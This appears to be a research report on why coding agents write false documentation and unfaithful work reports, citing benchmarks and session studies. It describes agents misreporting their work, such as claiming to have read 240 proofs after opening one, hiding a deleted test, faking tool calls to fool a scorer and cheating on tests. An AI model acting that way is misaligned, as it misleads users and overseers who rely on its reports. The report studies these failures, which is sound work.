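Long tasks can lead to a false document even if every file is saved. Anthropic found that some models wrap up their work too early as they near what they take to be the limit of their context window, a behaviour it calls "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was so strong that shortening the conversation did not solve it, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so not all coding agents have it.

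A README line describing a rate limiter takes up far less of the context window than a working limiter with tests. An agent that wraps up early could therefore finish the document and leave out the code. This is an inference, since Anthropic describes agents stopping early but doesn't say whether those agents wrote false documents.

A new agent also depends on what the handoff includes. Suppose the first agent wrote the RateLimiter stub and noted "rate limiter added, counting still to do". If a later summary shortens this to "rate limiter added", the second agent has little reason to doubt that the feature works and will probably document it.

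Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to know which parts of a conversation later steps will need, and that discarding the wrong ones can cause failures. Some harnesses remove old tool results to save space, and the removed results could include the only output showing that the limiter never refuses a request. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps a full log outside the context window so that the harness can retrieve earlier events, but something still has to prompt the second agent to look for them.

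The Antigravity user also suspected that the length of the work contributed. The session had lasted more than three hours, and an earlier turn had hit a limit on how much text the model could produce at once. The user did not test whether either caused the missing files.

### Rewards for work that looks finished

After a model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further by scoring its output and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores well. Suppose the score for a coding task depends on whether the tests pass and how complete the README looks. A false sentence about RATE_LIMIT would not lower that score and might raise it. Over many tasks, this scoring would train the model to list features whether or not the code contains them. *How to audit an iOS app that Cursor or Claude built* gives much the same explanation for the faults it describes, but offers no evidence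 for it.

Some ways of scoring READMEs have this weakness. Saleh and colleagues measured how closely the generated text resembled the original README, how well it covered 12 recommended sections, and how useful a language model judged it to be. In the 20 projects they examined by hand, 98% of the sections from the multi-agent system matched the recommended list, compared with 72% in the original READMEs. The originals lost points partly because they had project-specific sections. None of these measures directly checked whether the features existed, but Saleh and colleagues used them to compare systems, not to train a model.

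*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) argues more broadly that many evaluations reward an answer over a refusal, which encourages models to guess. A result from Dasu and colleagues fits this argument. In 19% of the invented responses, the model warned that the task might be impossible or that the package might not exist, then wrote the code anyway, which ignorance alone does not explain. The 19% is approximate because human and automatic labels for this behaviour agreed only 67% of the time.

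Liu and colleagues suggest that coarse rewards may be one reason their agents started writing before they had enough evidence. They cite an experiment in which training on final results alone made models' answers more accurate but their intermediate reasoning less accurate. They also suggest that, rewards aside, models may find it hard to judge when they have enough evidence.

Neither the review nor the paper by Liu and colleagues tested how changing a model's rewards affects its documentation. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, penalise only one for each documented feature its code lacks, and compare the READMEs they write for new projects.

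## What tests of agents' reports on their own work show

Coding agents often leave part of a job undone, and their final reports usually don't tell the user. In the most direct test so far, agents had to review a set of files and left some unopened in two-thirds of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Researchers who study real coding sessions also find many claims that the agent's own records don't support. It is much less clear whether the agents know these claims are false.

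### From final reports to READMEs

An agent can write its final report and the README from the same context, and neither has to compile. The false RATE_LIMIT sentence could appear in both with little change, as "Added rate limiting" in the report and "Requests are limited to 100 per minute" in the README. The same causes, such as an unchecked plan or a stub whose name suggests a working feature, can lead an agent to write either sentence. Reports are easier to study because researchers can compare them with the harness's log of every tool call.

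Agents' false work reports overlap most with aspirational documentation when the agent claims that something works. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had said that work was complete, behaved correctly or functioned when its records did not establish this. One agent added code to set up a database and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A README claim that the code set up the database automatically would have been false for the same reason.

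Those 339 claims include only problems that a user noticed. Users are less likely to notice a missing rate limiter than a server that fails on restart, so the collection may undercount false claims that features like rate limiters exist.

A report can also be wrong when the README is accurate. An agent may claim to have run all the tests when it ran none, yet the rate limiter described in the README may still work. Or an agent may truthfully report that it documented rate limiting in the README when the code has none. Unlike most of a README's readers, the person who receives a report may be about to judge the work. Error rates for reports show what agents tend to write when they have done less than they were asked to do, but these differences mean they can't be used as error rates for READMEs.

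### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a plan for a software team's next round of work (519). The prompts also ask the agent how it scoped its review, so describing what it covered is part of the task.

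The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own harnesses and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Each model attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file, even if that line came from a single search result. When an agent left any file untouched, a language model compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of untouched files. It labelled the run an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if the agent left it out, and an overclaim if the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims misleading. The labels depend on what the agent did and wrote, and require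 no judgement about its intentions.

| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
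| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| All | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

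In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. A true statement can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. A README that says "Includes a RateLimiter class" can mislead in the same way if the class is a stub that never refuses a request.

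Agents can also disclose what they have not checked. In one run of the proof review, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and described 113 others, which it had not read, as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The proprietary models, at least, had room in their context windows for every file, so lack of space doesn't explain why they stopped before opening them all. The largest scenario would fill 76% of the smallest of these windows, and the other four would each fill 27% or less.

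The rates do not describe ordinary work, however. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files, with nested folders and evidence spread across several files, because smaller and simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The labels also come from a language model. It gave the same answer in all eight repeats for 91% of the incomplete runs, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Where the answers varied, they were mostly split between omission and overclaim, so the 80.4% for both together is more reliable than the 52.8% for overclaims alone.

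The rule for touching a file favours the agents, because a run can count as complete even when the agent leaves many lines unread. In one such run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs, read only 57% of their lines and reported having read all the files.

### Missed defects and work done by subagents

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. The rate for omissions was 42.0%.

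Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence for them and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim therefore didn't cause the agent to miss the defect, but it removes the user's reason to check the unread files. Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Even so, an honest report of incomplete work lets the user know that some of it remains to be done.

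Some harnesses let an agent hand parts of a job to subagents, other agents that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested six of the models in another 1,200 runs, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. Reviews were incomplete in 342 of the 600 runs without subagents and in 195 of the 600 runs with them. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading was higher with subagents, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%.

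Subagents were better for the user than these percentages suggest. The number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to about 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The reviews that were still incomplete may also have been the harder ones. Even so, subagents mostly reduced the number of gaps and did not make agents more willing to disclose them.

The main agent may know only what its subagents told it, as in a handoff between sessions. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

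### Reports from real sessions

OverclaimBench has the advantage of a known task, but developers do not usually ask agents to review 519 documents. SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects, gives a better idea of everyday reports.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions against the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.2%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully establish it, so some of these claims may have been true. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is weaker than having two people label the reports separately.

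In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the same collection, SWE-chat. Overselling included false, misleading and overconfident statements, and a case was severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. This result does not conflict with the 37.2% figure, which would include a report with one unsupported sentence about a test, because such a report probably would not count as severe overselling. The severe rate was only 0.1% in coding sessions from Transluce, which published the study, so it may depend heavily on who uses the agents and for what.

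Neither figure measures the share of reports that describe a missing feature. Yang and colleagues' sample includes false claims about what the agent observed and why something failed, as well as claims of success.

### What reports leave out

Even a report without false claims covers little of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed all 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in the release of SWE-chat it used. For the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, it matched each claim in the report to at most one logged action. The average report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

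The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, since a user would not want to read a list of all 59 actions. But the reports were also a poor guide to the kinds of work the agents did. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. A user who reads "Added rate limiting" usually cannot tell whether the agent sent 101 requests to test it or only searched the code for RATE_LIMIT.

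In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the agent's report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. A short report is therefore a weak sign that the work will turn out badly.

### Drifting back towards the plan

The previous section suggested that an agent might turn its plan into a description of finished work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a related pattern in the order of the agent's steps. They reduced the plan, the log of tool calls and the final report to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. They then calculated what they call a repair index:

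repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, write the limiter and run the tests. It does only the first two but reports all three. The report matches the plan on all three steps and the log on two of the three, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

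The median index was zero across the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the greatest departures, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work.

Part of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove this effect. Repeating the calculation with reports from unrelated sessions would show how much of the correlation this effect explains.

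The index is also coarse. Running a test and listing a folder are both "execute" steps, so a report can match the plan's sequence without containing a false sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore do not conclude from the index that reports are inaccurate about results.

They tried to measure false claims directly, but their method failed a check against hand coding. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. One human coder judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 55 (56%). The human accepted 36 claims as supported and the model accepted 66, so they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

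The model found 35.3% of all claims unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude only that this figure is probably too low, because the model was lenient towards the agents. The hand-coded sample doesn't provide a better estimate of the overall rate, because they chose it to cover each type of verdict.

An unsupported claim can also be true. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text and had never run them. The tests might have passed if it had run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described, which is possible, but nothing in the log establishes what the agent believed.

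### Whether the rates are falling

AI companies now look for these problems in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude 5 models, which describe the models' tests and risks, include scores for false claims that work is complete. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours in its coding traffic. Test scores can't be compared with a list of behaviours seen in use, so these cards can't establish a trend.

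The independent studies show little sign of a clear improvement. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may have helped anyway, since Smyth and colleagues did not test o3 for comparison, and admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting to stopping halfway through a long but feasible one.

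Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of the problems. That share could grow even if inaccurate reports became less frequent, as long as other problems declined faster. In the subagent experiment, Smyth and colleagues found that when a review was incomplete, a model's capability had no detectable effect on how often its report was misleading, within either the Claude or the GPT family.

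### Whether the agent knows

A false report could come from ignorance, carelessness, learned presentation or deception. An ignorant agent lacks the information that would correct its claim. A careless agent has that information in its context, or could easily get it, but doesn't check. Learned presentation means training has taught the model to describe work as finished whether or not it is. Deception requires that the agent internally represent the claim as false and make it in order to mislead.

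An agent may plausibly not know its report is false when a subagent supplied the claim or a tool wrongly reported success. Ignorance is a poor explanation for an agent that reports reading 240 proofs after opening one. Even then, the context contains no statement that 239 proofs are unread. To notice this, the agent has to compare the list of files with its own tool calls, much as it has to search the code to discover that a rate limiter is missing.

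Agents may be better at reporting failures they can see. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 160 undisturbed runs in which the agents never warned of a problem in their reports, even when an agent had undone its own work. The author then cut off some sessions halfway through, which brought back the login page. In those runs, Mistral Small reported the interruption honestly 18 times out of 20. That fits ignorance or carelessness better than a general policy of hiding failure, though the result is small and covers only one model.

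Smyth and colleagues also describe a case that looks like carelessness. They gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It reported checking the proof line by line. They suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it, though they have not established this. An agent documenting a RateLimiter stub might similarly describe a working rate limiter instead of the stub.

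Some evidence suggests that scoring can teach a model to add reassurances. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. OpenAI similarly attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

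False claims of completion could also arise without a grader having been fooled. Smyth and colleagues point out that a model might have done all the work it reported during training because the tasks were easy. Its training would then contain no examples of it claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. On longer tasks, the model might stop early and still claim to have finished. They have not tested either explanation.

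Some agents left facts out of their reports that had clearly been in their reasoning shortly before. In an example from Zhang's study, an agent converting a set of software tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed one failing test and that most of the main functionality remained intact. In the published excerpt of its report to the user, it listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and did not mention the deletion. Since the agent knew about the deletion, it might have intended to mislead the user, or it might have treated the deletion as a detail that a summary could leave out.

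An agent can also reinterpret a fact while reasoning, before it writes its report. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of agents that promoted a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. When a charity politely turned the tool down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", and told the other agents that the charity had validated it. The agent may have believed this by then, in which case the false claim was not a lie.

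Coding agents do sometimes deceive deliberately. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. This is hard to explain as carelessness, since the agents expected the transcripts to be checked. But they were trying to beat a scoring system, so the case is weak evidence about why an agent adds a false sentence to a README.

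*ALEval* gave six models programming tasks where they could cheat to pass the tests, then asked each model whether it had cheated. Five of the six admitted it in more than 98% of the cases where they had. The paper interprets this as a sign of confusion about the task more than bad intent. However, three of the models cheated on fewer than 5% of the 103 tasks, so their admission rates are based on only a few cases. A direct question can also prompt a model to review its work, so a truthful answer doesn't show what it had recognised when it wrote the report.

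Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of honesty, avoids part of this problem by asking for the model's belief separately. It then pressures the model to state something else and compares the two answers. This distinguishes a mistaken model, which gives the same wrong answer both times, from one that contradicts its own belief. The questions are about facts such as poverty rates, not the model's own actions.

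A similar experiment could use the unfinished web service. Researchers would have an agent build it under conditions that often leave the limiter as a stub, then copy the session just before the agent writes the README. They would ask one copy whether the service refuses the 101st request in a minute, without letting it open any more files, and ask another to write the README. If the first copy answers "yes" and the second documents the limiter, the agent is mistaken about the code. If the first answers "no" but the second still documents the limiter, the agent had the correct information and did not use it in the README.

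Carelessness, a learned habit of presenting work as finished, or deception could still explain that second result. To test for carelessness, researchers could add a plain note to the context saying that the limiter is a stub. An agent that had merely failed to check should then get the README right. To test for deception, they could tell some agents that a reviewer will test every documented feature and tell others that nobody will. If agents make the false claim mainly when they expect no check, they are adapting to the chance of being caught. If they make it equally often in both groups, despite the note, the learned habit becomes the more likely explanation.

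## What happens when people and later agents rely on the document

A later agent will probably act on a false sentence it finds in a project's files. When researchers made a project's written instructions contradict its code, agents followed the instructions in about nine out of ten choices, and some did so after noticing the contradiction. However, those experiments used outdated conventions. No published experiment appears to have planted a description of a feature that never existed and tracked what later sessions did with it. Evidence about human readers is even more limited, coming from one small study of edits and a few reports from people who run software projects.

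### How agents use documents

Agents write documentation almost as often as they read it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen) covers 557 SWE-chat sessions, in which agents read or searched for documents 1,615 times and created or edited them 1,401 times.

Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the 3,033 documentation events and working notes for 25.1%. Both were read about as often as they were written, with 545 reads and 526 writes for instruction files and 382 reads and 367 writes for working notes. In a separate set of 33,097 agent pull requests, 692 changed an AGENTS.md file and 362 changed a CLAUDE.md file, both of which guide later sessions.

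After consulting a document, agents ran a test within the next three events 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% after other events. This is a lift of 0.23, meaning that testing was about a quarter as likely as usual. After adjusting for the stage of the work, the position in the session, the session's length and the type of agent, Gao and Chen found an odds ratio of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.60. An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

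So agents rarely test the software right after reading a README's claim about it. Reading doesn't necessarily discourage testing, though, since an agent that has just read a plan to decide what to build next may have nothing new to test.

Gao and Chen also looked for cases in which an agent read a document and then ran a test or build to check the code against it, but found none. About eight consultations were followed by a test within three events, so they presumably counted only a stricter pattern, such as a test immediately after the reading. The records also wouldn't show any comparison that the model made only in its reasoning.

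The order in which agents work is more encouraging. In 4,386 multi-commit pull requests that changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first in 2,076, the documentation first in 440, and both in the same commit in 1,870. Code came first 4.7 times as often as documentation did. An agent that writes the README last can at least look at the existing code, though it can still mistake an unfinished RateLimiter class for a working one.

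These counts cover only documents stored as separate files. They leave out code comments, websites and the instruction files that a harness loads automatically, so agents encounter instruction files more often than the counts show. The 25.1% for working notes is provisional because a language model classified the ambiguous file names and no person validated its labels.

### One false claim across three sessions

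The rate-limit example shows how agents can form a loop by reading and writing documentation. In the first session, a user asks for a web service with rate limiting. The agent leaves the limiter as a stub, writes the README sentence and marks "rate limiting" as done in its progress file. The agent in the next session will have both files but not the conversation.

In session two, the user asks the agent to finish the remaining features. The agent reads the progress file, skips rate limiting because it is marked done, and builds the next item. All the tests pass because none of them covers the limiter.

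In session three, the user asks for a login page and a security guide. The agent reads in the README that the service limits requests, so it builds the login page without protection against password guessing. It writes in the guide, "The rate limit restricts password guessing to 100 attempts per minute." But the code has no rate limit, so an attacker can try passwords as fast as the server will answer. The false claim now appears in two documents, and deleting it from the README would leave it in the guide.

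*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two effects seen in this story. An error propagates when it affects what a later agent does, as when the agent skips the limiter in session two. It is reproduced when it influences what goes into a new record, as in the security guide. Reproduction makes the error harder to remove, and a reader who finds the same claim in two places may be more likely to believe it.

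Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, relays a practitioner's account that resembles session two. An agent resumed a task and inherited a nearly completed task list and a working copy of the project with no unsaved edits. The earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. Jarmak points out that the list and the clean working copy came from the same failed attempt, so their apparent agreement added no independent evidence. The README and the progress file in the rate-limit example also agree because they share a source.

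Agents sometimes ignore a record of finished work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes a task in which the notes recorded that an earlier agent had already updated the address on an order, yet two models updated it again. Repeating work is a mistake if the notes are right, but if they wrongly described a feature as finished, it would lead the agent to build the missing feature. Such repetition seems to be rare, since those two cases were the only ones in the 19 tasks that the researchers inspected for it.

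Research on agents with long-term memory provides indirect evidence for the rest of the loop. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what personal assistants store about past conversations. When the assistants stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information. A coding agent makes a similar error when it records a planned rate limiter as finished, although it has code to check and a personal assistant does not.

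Once an error is in memory, it tends to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted records in the memory of a model that answered questions about conversations with images. By the end of the conversations, 80% of them remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model learned that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the record appeared to support the answer. The test used one model and 20 scenes, so the percentages may not apply to other agents.

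### When the instructions contradict the code

An agent in session three might open the limiter's code and see that the limiter never refuses a request, but it is uncertain whether the agent would then trust the code over the document. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested a similar conflict using 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, one file asked the agent to write messages with the print command, while the code used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

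The new code matched the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

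Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found the same preference in 39 out of 39 trials. They also measured what a wrong document costs compared with having none. The agents wrote code that handled things like money and dates, where one way of doing each was clearly better. Storing money as whole cents, for example, avoids the rounding errors of decimal fractions. The existing code always used the better way:

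| Written standard | Choices that used the better way |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Demands the worse way | 0% |

The bottom two rows suggest that a wrong standard is worse than none, because it stops agents from following the good example in the code.

Both experiments are about rules, which limits what they imply about feature claims. A team may write a rule to move away from its existing code, so an agent that follows the rule isn't necessarily making a mistake. A feature claim such as "Requests are limited to 100 per minute" describes the service and gives the agent no instruction to follow.

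Xu and Wu suggest that an instruction file influences an agent more than code does because of how each reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. A README that the agent opens itself also arrives as tool output, so if this explanation is right, it should have less influence than an instruction file and no advantage over the code.

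To support their explanation, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling agents to follow the existing code when the file and the code disagree, and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code. But a direct request to follow the code might work wherever it appeared. A better test of the explanation would put the same outdated sentence in the instruction file for some runs and in the README for others.

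### Paths that lead nowhere

Some false claims cause an error as soon as an agent acts on them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* studied three real instruction files, each with a line that had become outdated when code moved to another folder or file. One line gave a test command, one the steps for adding a component, and one the location of a piece of code. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed 22 small bugs in these projects with the outdated line left as it was, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

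| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The location made no difference because no task required that code, but the test command mattered in nearly every run because agents test a fix before they finish. After the researchers removed the outdated steps, agents in 20 runs still tried the old folder, having guessed it from the layout of the code.

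The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions, but the outdated command interfered with how they checked their work. It pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. Because the agents had passed its output through a program that kept only the first or last few lines, the system reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests.

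Agents usually found the right place within a few steps, but they rarely told the user about the problem. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned it. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would be given the same old path.

The high recovery rate in these runs is a poor guide to what happens when a document describes a feature that was never built. An agent looking for tests in a folder that moved can find them elsewhere, but no search will find the missing limiter. The login page from session three also works without the limiter, so the agent has no error to recover from.

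Sometimes a later agent needs something that the document describes but that does not exist. Mohammadi and colleagues removed files that held values an agent needed for its task. In 17 of 46 runs, the agent reported that it could not continue. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its runs, but GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 never did and produced wrong code each time. Claude Haiku created the missing file itself in three of its eight runs. If a README mentions a file of rate limits that nobody wrote, an agent like Haiku might invent one, which would make the README look more accurate.

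### What reviewers catch

A reviewer could catch a false description by comparing the document with the code, but this is harder if the reviewer is another agent with the same files. In *Your AI Spec Is Already Stale*, Vitaly D. describes a news digest tool whose project file still contained a scoring formula from before a rewrite. Agents read this file at the start of every task. He argues that one agent would write code based on the file and another would review that code against the same file. He found the outdated formula by comparing the file with the code, and reports no case in which a reviewing agent approved bad code because of it. He also promotes his own tool for finding such errors.

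Human reviewers seem to leave most of what agents write in place. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) compared 1,478 documentation pull requests by agents with 519 by people, all from the AIDev collection. They then found 119 files in which a person's commit followed an agent's, and counted the lines the agent had added and the lines the person deleted. In 41 files (34.5%), the person deleted nothing. In 17, the person deleted more lines than the agent had added. By this count, an average of 86.8% of the added lines remained in the other 102 files, which include the 41.

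A line can survive because it is correct, because the reviewer missed an error, or because the person was editing something else. Yamasaki and colleagues did not check whether the lines were true, and they give no comparable figure for documentation written by people. They counted deletions without tracing individual lines, so some of the deleted text may not have been the agent's. Some of the 119 files may not be documentation, since 29.0% of the agents' "documentation" pull requests changed only other kinds of file, as did 16.6% of those by people.

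Acceptance rates don't show whether maintainers catch false documentation. Gao and Chen found that maintainers merged 81.1% of agents' closed pull requests that changed documentation and 75.0% of those that changed only code, but the uncertainty is too large to establish a difference. Maintainers reject many pull requests whose descriptions don't match the changes, but a pull request can add a false sentence to the README and still describe that change accurately.

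### What users run into

Users misled by documentation often complain to the maintainers. *Important Consideration*, a forum post by someone who maintains packages for OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, reports that several users had contacted the maintainer about "bugs" after relying on information from DeepWiki, a tool that automatically generates documentation for public GitHub projects. The users had spent time on software that was not necessarily broken, and the maintainer then had to work out that the documentation was wrong.

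A chatbot's false claim can have the same effect without any document. According to *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, ChatGPT told people they could create an account on Soundslice, a sheet music website, and import guitar music written in plain text to hear it played. Soundslice had never supported this. A stream of uploaded ChatGPT screenshots puzzled Soundslice's maker for weeks before he found the cause.

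In both cases, users noticed that something didn't work and the maintainers heard about it. A missing rate limiter is harder to notice. An operator who trusts the README may leave out other protection, such as a rate limit on the server in front of the service. The first sign of the missing feature could then be an outage, a large hosting bill or a stolen account.

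## Changing the document or changing the code when the gap is found

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "The README promises rate limiting and there is none," but doesn't say what to do about it. The agent could build the limiter, delete the sentence, soften it to "designed to support rate limiting", move it to a list of future work, or ask what the user wants. No published experiment appears to have put agents in this position and counted their choices, so the evidence on what they tend to do comes from related situations.

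| Response | Work involved | Tests at risk | What the project's files contain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the limiter | Code, tests and several design decisions | Any that send more than 100 requests in a minute | The original sentence, now true |
| Delete the sentence | One line | None | Nothing about rate limiting |
| Soften the sentence | A few words | None | A vague claim |
| Move it to future work | One line, moved and reworded | None | The requirement, marked as unbuilt |
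| Ask the user | One message and a wait | None | The false sentence, until the user answers |

Softening the claim may be the worst of the five options, even though it looks like a compromise. An operator who reads "designed to support rate limiting" may still assume that the service has it. A reviewer also can't refute the new wording by sending 101 requests in a minute, because the result wouldn't show what the service was designed to support.

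If the user is available, the agent can easily ask whether to change the document or the code. An agent working overnight might instead mark the sentence as describing an unbuilt feature and leave the question for the morning.

### Why the text is easier to change

Agents may tend to edit the document rather than the code, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. Deleting the line is much less work than building a limiter, and it breaks no test. If the user wrote "make these consistent", either change satisfies the literal request, and deleting the line lets the agent finish sooner.

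Agents often guess wrong when a request leaves something open. Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 real coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 27% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the developer had left something important out of the request. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

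In 10% of the episodes, the agent made the opposite mistake and went beyond the request, sometimes by treating a question as permission to change the code. For example, a user who asks why the README mentions rate limiting may not want the agent to add it.

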